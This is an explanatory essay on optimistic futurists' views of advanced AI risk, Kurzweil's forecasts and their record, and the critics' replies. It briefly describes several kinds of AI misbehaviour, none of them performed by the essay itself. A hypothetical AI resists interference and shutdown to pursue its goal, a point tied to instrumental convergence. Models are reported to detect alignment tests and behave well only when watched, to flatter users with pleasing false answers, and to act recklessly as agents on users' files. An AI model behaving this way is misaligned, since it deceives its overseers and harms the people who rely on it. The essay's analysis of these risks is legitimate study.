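# Optimistic futurist views on advanced AI risk and their critics

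## Who the optimists are and which dangers they accept

Since the 1990s a number of inventors, investors and writers have forecast that machines will overtake human intelligence, in some forecasts within decades, and that people will be better off for it. The best known is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who works at Google. Others include Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, the investor Marc Andreessen, the programmer Vitalik Buterin and the magazine editor Kevin Kelly. Most of them also say that AI could cause a catastrophe. Their critics often agree that machines will overtake human intelligence but expect a worse outcome, so much of the dispute is about what happens once very capable AI exists.

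### Terms and the basic worry

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a skilled person. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. *Singularity* is a looser word that usually means a period of technological change too fast for unaided people to follow. The mathematician John von Neumann used it in the 1950s for a point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly fast, and *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) credits a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge with making it popular. In 2005 Kurzweil defined it similarly, as change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly (quoted in Williams, *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil*). But he also uses the word for the merger of human and machine intelligence, which he expects around 2045,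 according to a Cato Institute review of his 2024 book.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI could contribute to one through misuse, meaning people using it for destructive ends such as designing a virus, or through a failure of alignment. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, even when everyone in charge of it means well. This definition leaves open whose intentions should count. In a September 2026 interview, excerpted in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Altman asked what alignment means if different parts of humanity disagree.

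The worry about misalignment applies even to a machine without malice or feelings. In the standard illustration, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent system whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. As Burden explains, the system could make more by converting the Earth and everyone on it into a factory, and it would have a reason to stop anyone who interfered, because interference means fewer paperclips. Ordering it to make one million paperclips and then shut down safely does not help much. The system can never be wholly certain that it counted correctly, so it has a reason to keep counting with whatever resources it can get.

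Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, generalised the point. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and acquires more resources, so systems with very different goals would tend to seek those same things. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. His orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, so a more intelligent machine isn't necessarily kinder. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, concludes that an AI could harm people without hating them, since killing them would free material it could use. Burden also points out a weakness in the argument, which treats an advanced AI as a maximiser that weighs every action against one overall measure of success. People are intelligent without behaving like that, and nobody has shown that a superintelligence would have to.

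### The dangers Kurzweil accepts

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) has a long chapter on dangers, which he groups under genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR). He uses "robotics" mainly to mean "strong AI", his term for AI at or above human level.

Genetics came first because the tools already existed. Kurzweil wrote that an ordinary college bioengineering laboratory had been able since the 1980s to make pathogens potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Few natural viruses both spread easily and kill most of their victims. An engineered virus could do both, after a long incubation period that hides its spread. Kurzweil cites a 2001 experiment in Australia in which researchers inadvertently made the mousepox virus resistant to its vaccine. He also cites Dark Winter, a war game at Johns Hopkins University that produced an estimate of one million deaths from ordinary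 smallpox released in three American cities. He had left such scenarios out of a book he wrote in the mid-1980s because he feared giving someone the idea.

The danger from nanotechnology comes from self-copying. Nanobots, or microscopic robots, would be useful only in their trillions, so Kurzweil expects engineers to make them replicate. If the limits on copying failed, they could consume living matter for its carbon, a scenario known as grey goo. Kurzweil estimates the speed from the number of carbon atoms in the Earth's biomass, on the order of 10⁴⁵, and in one nanobot, about 10⁶. Converting all the biomass would therefore take 10³⁹ nanobots. A single nanobot would reach that number after about 130 doublings, since 2¹³⁰ is roughly 10³⁹. At 100 seconds per doubling, the minimum that the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas proposed, this would take about three and a half hours.

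Because nanobots travel slowly, the destruction would take weeks, but Kurzweil describes a way to avoid this delay. The nanobots first spread unnoticed, using one part in 10¹⁵ of the carbon, and then multiply everywhere at once, which takes 50 doublings, or about ninety minutes. Errors in the atom counts matter little, because a thousandfold error adds or removes only ten doublings. The estimate depends much more on the assumption that someone can build a machine that copies itself in the open, finding its own energy and materials.

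Kurzweil expects each of these dangers to last until the next technology arrives. Nanobot medicine was to protect against engineered viruses in the 2020s, and strong AI would later protect against hostile nanobots, but his sequence includes no later technology to protect against strong AI. He calls "unfriendly" AI, the danger that most troubles alignment researchers, an even more compelling existential risk than the others. He admits that there is "no purely technical strategy that is workable" against it, because a greater intelligence will always find a way around the precautions of a lesser one. He recommends fostering liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society now, in the hope that machines which grow out of that society will carry its values. "If this sounds vague, it is," he writes.

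Kurzweil also considered more exotic threats, including particle-accelerator accidents, asteroids, hostile aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation that someone might switch off, but he ranked them all low. He took nuclear war seriously. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) still lists it, alongside new biochemical threats, grey goo and AI running out of control, according to Honigmann's review in *The Spectator*.

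Kurzweil (2024) also concedes in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an extract from the 2024 book, that AI is inherently dual-use, meaning that the same capability serves good and bad ends. A drone that brings medicine to a cut-off hospital can later carry a bomb to it. An AI general enough to stop a nuclear attack would also be useful for offence. If he is right, developers cannot simply build the safe capabilities and leave out the dangerous ones.

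Kurzweil also admits the danger of arms races. He thinks few people would want their own side to obey a ban on autonomous weapons while an enemy ignored it, and he applies similar reasoning to superintelligence. Military powers have strong incentives to race for it because it could decide a war and enrich whoever has it. He says a race makes misuse more likely and raises the chance that developers neglect alignment. Companies face similar pressure. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, reports that Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic on ways for people to supervise advanced AI, said in September 2026 that those closest to the technology are the most alarmed and that competition keeps them building it anyway.

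Kurzweil nevertheless ends the extract "cautiously optimistic". One reason he gives is that humanity found the wisdom to avoid nuclear war, which most people around him in his youth thought almost inevitable. But in an earlier book he repeats a reported estimate by President Kennedy that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one in three and a one in two chance of ending in full nuclear war. If Kennedy was anywhere near right, luck was a large part of why humanity avoided it.

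### Four kinds of optimist

Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, rejects the central danger, that AI will take over, but accepts that people can misuse it. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), published in June, calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error because software is not alive and doesn't want anything. Guzman (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* that he agrees AI makes crime and other harmful acts easier. He wants people to use AI to defend against them.

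Kurzweil regards the dangers as real but manageable. In June 2024 he said that AI creates new threats but also radically improves our ability to deal with them, and that its powers should be spread widely.

Buterin and Amodei think the outcome depends on whether people deliberately steer the technology. Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in *My techno-optimism* (November 2023) that people should speed up defensive and decentralising technologies ahead of others, a programme he calls d/acc. Amodei's fullest statement, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), sets out five risks to civilisation, among them AI systems that develop aims of their own, small groups that obtain biological weapons, and governments that use AI to build a global tyranny. He asked for export controls on critical hardware and legal limits on AI surveillance. According to Axios' *Behind the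 Curtain* (2026), he expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two.

Amodei belongs among the optimists, despite writing such a list, because he thinks the measures can work. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. But nobody may apply the remedies in time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Altman's attitude is close to this group's. In the September 2026 interview, he said he gets nervous when he hears that people think they have sufficiently solved alignment and can carry on training because their model is "a nice guy".

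Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, thinks both the hopes and the fears are overstated because change comes gradually. He told Gilman in September 2026 that it seems "kind of silly" to expect either heaven on earth or extinction and nothing in between. He calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects gradual and uneven improvement with new problems at every step. He also thinks a singularity is visible only in retrospect, and gives language as an example that nobody living through it could have announced. His view is a good reason to distrust precise dates for a singularity, but it is less reassuring about safety, since a series of small steps can still lead to a bad outcome.

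Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the field differently in *Making AI Inevitable*, by whether people expect AI to transform society at all. This puts Kurzweil in the same camp as Bostrom, one of the chief critics, though Kurzweil treats the transformation as destiny, while Bostrom thinks it likely if present trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible. Fisher and Severini also report a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 over fears about AI, that the difference between optimists and pessimists is one of mood and that he himself is "mildly depressed". He may be partly right, but a person's mood doesn't determine whether their argument is sound.

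### The critics

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was the first critic to reach a wide public, and he got his alarm from Kurzweil. Kurzweil had given him the manuscript of a forthcoming book, and the two ran into each other in a bar at Lake Tahoe in September 1998. Joy responded with a *Wired* cover story in 2000, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which called for limits on technologies that are too dangerous to develop. Organisers then invited the two men to debate each other. Kurzweil recalls that he often spent most of his time on stage defending Joy's claim that the dangers were feasible. They disagreed about how much research to give up, but less than the publicity suggested, as Joy later told Kurzweil that he had never intended a broad ban.

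Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued in *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002) that designers should build such machines to value human happiness and that governments should regulate them. Eliezer Yudkowsky was hopeful at first, and in 2000 he founded the institute now called MIRI to build a safe superintelligence. Burden describes how the institute later stopped trying to speed up the technology and turned to its dangers. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the case about these dangers to general readers in 2014.

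Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the problem is giving machines fixed objectives. He names it after King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched turn to gold also applied to his food. *Why ASI Alignment Is Hard* compares the same problem to an overly literal genie, since an obedient system does what its owners said rather than what they meant. In 2026 Russell told Gilman that the head of an AI company had privately described a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl as the best available outcome, because governments would not act without one. The story is second-hand and the executive is anonymous, so it is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

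### Who has money in it

Most of the optimists stand to gain if the public believes them. AI is central to many of the start-ups in which Andreessen invests, as Guzman pointed out when the essay appeared. Altman and Amodei run companies that sell AI. Kurzweil is a principal researcher at Google. Fortune also lists him as an adviser to Subsense, which works on connecting brains to computers, so he has an interest in the merger he predicts. Buterin became famous and wealthy through Ethereum, a decentralised technology of the kind his programme favours. Kelly, known as a writer and editor, seems to have a much smaller stake.

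People can also profit from warning about AI. Andreessen borrows an economists' account of alcohol prohibition in the United States, in which sincere Baptists campaigned for the ban and bootleggers grew rich from it. He says the bootleggers of AI are chief executives who want regulation because it would shut out new competitors. By that argument, Amodei profits from his warnings. Quartz made a milder version of the complaint when it described his January 2026 essay as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital".

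Andreessen extends the charge to academics and safety researchers, who he says are paid to spread fear. The evidence for this is thinner. Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, followed one of the links Andreessen cited and found researchers already employed at Stanford who had reported many benefits of AI along with some concerns. Critics also sometimes invest in the technologies they fear. By 2005, Joy was a venture capitalist investing in nanotechnology for renewable energy. Andreessen concedes that attacking critics' motives is not enough and that their arguments need an answer on their merits.

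### The claims the optimistic case needs

No single argument leads from "AI will overtake people" to "that will be good". Kurzweil's version is the most complete, and it depends on roughly the following chain of claims.

1. AI advances fast enough to deliver the promised benefits, and predictably enough for people to prepare.
2. Advanced AI ends up with aims that people can live with, because designers succeed in aligning it, because markets reward well-behaved systems, or because it grows out of human culture.
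3. People merge with the machines or keep some other hold on them.
4. Defences against engineered viruses, cyberattacks and other misuse keep pace with the attacks.
5. Spreading AI widely protects more people than it endangers.
6. The dangers that progress removes, such as disease and perhaps war, outweigh those it adds.
7. Companies and governments accept whatever limits remain necessary, in spite of the race between them.

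The optimists' case depends most on the claim about aims. Better defences and wider access help only if AI systems do what their users want, and neither would help against a superintelligence that did not. Andreessen's case against a machine takeover depends entirely on his view that AI has no aims at all. Kelly's case would lose little without rapid progress. Amodei's and Buterin's cases depend heavily on whether people will actually steer AI's development, and the arms race that Kurzweil concedes is the main reason to think they might not.

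## Forecasts of how fast AI will advance, and their record

Kurzweil first argues that progress is fast and predictable. He bases this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns.

### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) claims that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. In his account, engineers use today's computers to design better ones, which make the next round of design quicker. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on it, which speeds up progress again. He regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution, which he thinks accelerated in the same way.

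Kurzweil complains that most forecasters extrapolate linearly: they look at the last few years and expect the same amount of progress in each year to come. If a quantity starts at P₀ and grows by a fixed amount *a* each year, it reaches P₀ + *at* after *t* years. If it doubles every *T* years, it reaches P₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*). The two kinds of growth are hard to tell apart at first. For example, a quantity that starts at 100 and doubles every ten years grows by about 7 in its first year, so a linear forecaster expects about 170 after a decade and 800 after a century, when it actually reaches 200 and 102,400.

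The early internet is one of Kurzweil's examples. In the 1980s it grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes over two years, and the public didn't notice. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million nodes in the same amount of time, and the growth was obvious.

Kurzweil's mathematical model has two assumptions. Computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, W, so V = c₁W. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows exponentially, as W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). Kurzweil then adds that spending on computing also grows exponentially. This makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially, which he calls double exponential growth. (The last formula in his essay contains an error and simplifies to an exponential of *t*², which grows more slowly, but his assumptions do lead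 to double exponential growth.) As evidence he plots 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001.

The second assumption is the weak point because it leaves out the possibility that discoveries get harder. Suppose new knowledge becomes harder to find in proportion to what people already know, so that dW/dt = c₂V/W. The W cancels out and growth becomes linear. Feedback therefore accelerates growth only if it is strong enough to outpace the rising difficulty of discovery.

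Kurzweil does answer a related objection, that exponential growth always runs out of something, as when rabbits in Australia multiplied until they ran short of food and space. He agrees that any single method follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, but he argues that a new method takes over each time. He counts Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as the fifth method of computing to deliver exponential growth, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace it. Four successful replacements are decent evidence that people tend to find a new method when they badly want one, but not that they will find the next one in time.

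### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

Kurzweil's most quoted figure is that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He gave it in both the 2001 essay and *Promise and Peril* (2000), his reply to Bill Joy. It follows from assuming that the rate of progress doubles every decade and counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade then contains 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the last 10 × 1,024 = 10,240, for a total of 20,460. He seems to have used the same method for his claim that a hundred years of progress would fit into the first 25 years of the century, since the first two and a half decades would contain 20 + 40 + 40 = 100 years.

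This method exaggerates a little, because it applies the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If growth is continuous, the total is (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,760 years, and the first hundred years of progress take 30 calendar years. Kurzweil doesn't always use this method. In *Reinventing humanity* he counts 20 years of progress in the 14 years to 2014, where his usual method would give 36.

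The doubling time makes a far bigger difference. If the rate of progress doubled every twenty years, the century would contain only about 890 years of progress, and if it never doubled, 100. Kurzweil gets his doubling time from how often "paradigm shifts" occur, which depends on which events someone chooses to count. Engineers can measure calculations per second per dollar, but there is no unit for progress in general. The 20,000 years are best taken as an illustration of what would happen if something as broad as "progress" did compound.

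### Kurzweil's dates

His dates for hardware are more precise. Kurzweil estimates the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He then fits a double exponential to the historical data, in which $1,000 in year *y* buys 10^(6 × 3.4^((*y* − 1900)/100) − 11) calculations per second. On this curve, $1,000 buys the capacity of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains together around 2049. He says that even a large error in the brain estimate would change the dates only slightly, and his formula supports this. By the 2020s, computing power on the curve grows tenfold every three years, so a tenfold error would move the first date by three years.

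Kurzweil never claimed that hardware was enough. In 2001 he thought the most promising way to get the software was to copy the design of the brain, with nanobots scanning it from inside the capillaries by 2030. He forecasts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity around 2045. He has a $20,000 bet with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor that an AI will be able to pass as human by 2029.

AI didn't develop that way. But in the same essay Kurzweil suggested that computers would learn to read by the 2010s and could then work through all the world's literature, which is much closer to what happened. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes modern AI as mostly a matter of training a system to predict a very large body of data and then harnessing the intelligence that results. So Kurzweil's date could turn out right even though AI took a different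 route from the one he favoured.

### How his earlier predictions turned out

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019 and later years in enough detail to check. In early 2010 he said 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 were entirely or essentially correct, where "essentially" meant they would come true within a few years. In a later, longer assessment, he counted 127 of 147 predictions from this and other books as correct, or 86%.

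Outsiders rated Kurzweil's predictions much lower than he did. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong split the 2009 chapter into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine assessors judged 42% of them true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A separate group of volunteers judged 30% true and 57% false. Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment.

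Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 and 34 assessors, most of whom rated every statement. About half of the ratings were "false", another 15% were "weakly false", and about a quarter were on the true side. Kurzweil's predictions did distinctly worse over twenty years than over ten, even though most of them describe technologies that stay in use once they arrive, so the extra time should have helped.

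Part of the gap between Kurzweil's marks for his predictions and everyone else's comes from wording. In *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, published in IEEE Spectrum, John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, examined how Kurzweil defended disputed predictions. Kurzweil had predicted that displays built into glasses would project images into people's eyes, and he counted this as correct because some such products existed. He also said that many if not most chips in 2010 were three-dimensional, although a market survey expected such chips to have only about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015. Rennie thought Kurzweil's clearest successes were often unoriginal. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with foreseeing in 1990 that ordinary people would go online, but by 1987 the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up phone numbers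 and chat with strangers.

The percentages are also less exact than they look. One wrong assumption about chips can make a dozen predictions wrong, and an easy prediction counts as much as a bold one. For example, Kurzweil wrongly predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but he received a separate point for correctly predicting that local roads would still be mostly conventional.

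The kinds of predictions Kurzweil got wrong are more informative than his overall score. He did badly on physical devices (above all virtual reality), materials (such as carbon-nanotube chips) and biology. In 2001 he expected that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. His software predictions did better, though they tended to come true late. One commenter on Armstrong's results pointed out that speech recognition, automatic captions and translation apps became good only shortly before 2020, and that few people in 1999 would have predicted this from the methods of the time.

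He also confused what would be possible with what people would choose to do. He predicted that most meetings and most teaching would be remote by 2019, and assessors judged both predictions false. Both came true in 2020, when the pandemic led people to use technology that had been around for years.

If Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI is ten years early, it will arrive in 2039. If it takes twice as long as he predicted in 1999, it will arrive in 2059. But AGI depends mainly on software, where his record is best, and it doesn't depend on the public buying anything. His record is a good reason to distrust his dates for nanobots and longer lives. For AGI, there is now more direct evidence than one forecaster's record.

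### What the measurements of 2026 show

AI progress has sped up on several measures. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, fitted different curves to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Another common measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, at first found that the time horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports that it has doubled about every three and a half months among newer models, or about tenfold growth a year instead of threefold.

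In November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which AI companies usually keep secret. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text, and the loss measures how badly it does this on text it hasn't seen. If the model gives probability *p* to the piece that comes next, it scores −log *p*, and the loss is the average of these scores. A perfect predictor would score zero. The record covers 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code.

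*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times faster. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in nine months as it did in five years before.

There are several reasons not to project this striking jump forward. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, so most of the gains must have come from later stages of training. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which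 a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which also includes Anthropic's loss curve.

Conversely, OpenAI's loss has broken from its trend since February, while two broad indices of capability have stayed on theirs. METR's researchers suggested in December that the gap may arise because models differ in how well they use a longer answer, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), but they offer this only as a hypothesis. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the loss curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that the sample of text was small.

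A pseudonymous poster, gw (2026), gives a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company cleared a backlog, and the curve should flatten again once it is gone. This fits the long flat stretch before 2026 well, and another year of data should settle whether it is right.

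### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Kurzweil's law depends on each generation of machines helping to build the next, and in 2026 METR tried to measure this directly. A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research, using internal data on released and unreleased models and interviews with about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concluded that AI was speeding up the work. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance (figures summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). On a simple reading, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without that help, so AI supplies about two-fifths of its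 current speed.

The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

The blogger nostalgebraist has since offered a different reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still too weak to have been the cause. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later. Perhaps each company got a single boost from the same training method, and Anthropic got it later. If so, the doubling shows little about whether AI can accelerate its own development. METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors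 mattered more in late 2025.

Even if METR is right about the cause, progress might not keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the loop in three steps: better models do more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks the evidence for the first step is much stronger than it was. But research also needs computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it could cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, however many AI researchers there are. He concludes that a runaway acceleration is more likely than he used to think but still "far from inevitable". The model in Kurzweil's 2001 essay has no such bottleneck, because it assumes that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power and that nothing else limits it.

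Kurzweil's date for AGI, 2029, now falls within the range of serious forecasts. In 2010, Rennie reported that neuroscientists and AI researchers thought it highly unrealistic. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa described a simple model in METR's *Notes* that predicts AI will do 99% of AI research by about 2032. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, by naive extrapolation, AI is less than a year from full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems carry out the research that produces more capable ones. Amodei forecast a "country of geniuses" for 2027 or 2028 at the latest. These milestones differ from one another and from Kurzweil's, which is passing as human in conversation.

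### The optimism of slow change

Kelly, by contrast, is hopeful because he expects gradual improvement, with new problems at each step. He told Gilman that a singularity will always seem about to happen, because every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment before take-off. He is right about the mathematics, since doubling looks the same at every point on the curve. The "knee" that Kurzweil often mentions therefore depends only on the scale of the graph. Kurzweil accepts that growth remains finite and that there is no true break.

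But Kelly's argument works only while the doubling time is constant. The time horizon now doubles in half the time it used to, and people could notice that change as it happened. Steady exponential growth can also be very disruptive: if the time horizon grew tenfold each year, it would go from one-hour tasks to hundred-hour tasks in two years.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more developed case in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world but remained tools under human control. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Invention can be quick, but adoption can go only as fast as human institutions change. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electricity because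 they first had to redesign their buildings and working practices around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to adopt AI especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but because most used it seldom, it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They find this pace reassuring. If AI's effects take decades, they argue, companies, courts and regulators can learn from small failures before large ones happen, and building up society's resilience makes more sense than preparing for a sudden superintelligence.

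Capability evidence from 2026 makes it hard to argue that the technology itself is developing slowly. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the skills needed for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

The evidence on economic effects fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better, at least in software, where researchers have measured those effects most closely. METR's *Notes* report in March 2026 that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written code that passes a standard benchmark's tests, so test scores can exaggerate how useful a model is. Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, but the company's models improve only about twice as fast,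 so much of the gain in writing code doesn't carry over to the finished model. Even more of the gain is likely to be lost in a hospital or a ministry, which can't quickly run thousands of automatic tests.

However, adoption can be quick where users are keen. In METR's trials, AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that newer models speed them up considerably. That change took about a year in the field that builds AI.

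This is the biggest problem with taking comfort from "AI as Normal Technology." A hospital that takes ten years to adopt a diagnostic system doesn't delay the next model. If AI companies adopt AI quickly and everyone else adopts it slowly, very capable systems will exist long before most institutions have any experience with weaker ones. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about the economy, but their conclusion about safety also depends on progress inside the companies running into limits. The most concrete candidate for such a limit so far is the possible shortage of computing power that Davidson describes.

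### Less time for safeguards

Critics of Kurzweil's optimism often accept something like his timeline, and it makes them more worried. Laws, safety tests and international agreements take years to arrange, however fast the technology moves. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, as Kurzweil assumes, the 2020s contain nearly 60 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and an agreement that takes ten years to negotiate would regulate a technology two generations out of date. Mowshowitz said in November 2026 that "we are running out of time." He expects rapid self-improvement to go badly and probably to kill everyone.

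People also can't tell from a smooth trend what to prepare for. When OpenAI published its loss record, Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. A forecaster might correctly predict when loss will next fall without knowing whether models will get better at translation or at hacking. Some of the tests may also be getting weaker. According to METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit and two colleagues found that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from capability tests, often because the setting looks fake. A model that can do this could behave well only while researchers are watching.

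Kurzweil argues in response that defences accelerate too. In 2000 he pointed out that computer viruses had not destroyed the networks they infected, because programmers kept improving the protection, and he put the damage at less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers. People were fairly relaxed about viruses because they rarely killed anyone, and he expected the response to something deadly to be "vastly more intense". Forecasting can also help if companies use measures such as pretraining loss to agree on when to pause, as Pachocki proposes.

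The comparison with viruses becomes less apt as AI progress speeds up. Programmers learned to defend computers through thousands of small attacks, each of which left time to repair the damage and try again. Faster progress leaves fewer chances to learn this way between one generation of AI and the next, and a large enough disaster would leave none. AI could make up for some of the lost time by doing safety research itself, as it already speeds up other research, but people would then be relying on its work before they had finished checking whether it shares their aims.

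## Why optimists expect advanced AI to share human aims

Optimists give four main reasons to expect that advanced AI will share human aims, or at least won't act against them. They argue that customers will reject harmful systems, that machines have no drives of their own, that engineers can shape an AI far more precisely than parents can shape a child, and that people will notice the remaining faults in time to fix them. The second reason conflicts with the third, because if AI has no aims, as Andreessen believes, engineers have none to shape. But any one of the four would remove much of the worry about misalignment if it held for superintelligence.

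### The market as a filter

Kurzweil argues that each step towards superintelligence needs market acceptance, and that people build AI to solve real problems and have strong incentives to make it beneficial. He also expects AI to reflect human values because it grows out of an economy that people already run. He made much the same claim in 2005, when he called an open free-market system the best way to get human values into AI. He also expected people to merge with the machines, but the market argument doesn't depend on that.

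Optimists argue that AI systems go through a process of selection, in which customers abandon a system that harms them, its maker fixes or withdraws it, and the next generation starts from the versions that people kept. Some evidence supports this. Customers don't want AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) to wreck their files. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of an Anthropic safety report, gives a failure rate of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 on one test of such behaviour and 0.8% for the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

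But customers can reject only the faults they notice, and they will pay for a pleasing but false answer if they can't tell that it's false. Kurzweil concedes that AI systems may tell people what they want to hear, and that this risk will grow as the systems become more powerful. He also doubts that explanations will help much. Even the best human Go player, for example, wouldn't entirely follow a far stronger program's explanation of its moves.

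Markets are also bad at preventing harm to people who aren't part of the sale. An AI agent can please its user while damaging someone else's website, just as a factory can satisfy its customers while poisoning a river.

### Hibbard's objections

*Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (Hibbard, 2005) was the most direct reply to Kurzweil and appeared within weeks of his book. Bill Hibbard called the book good but said it failed to deal adequately with the dangers of AI. He was puzzled that Kurzweil described detailed disaster scenarios for genetic engineering and nanobots but none for AI.

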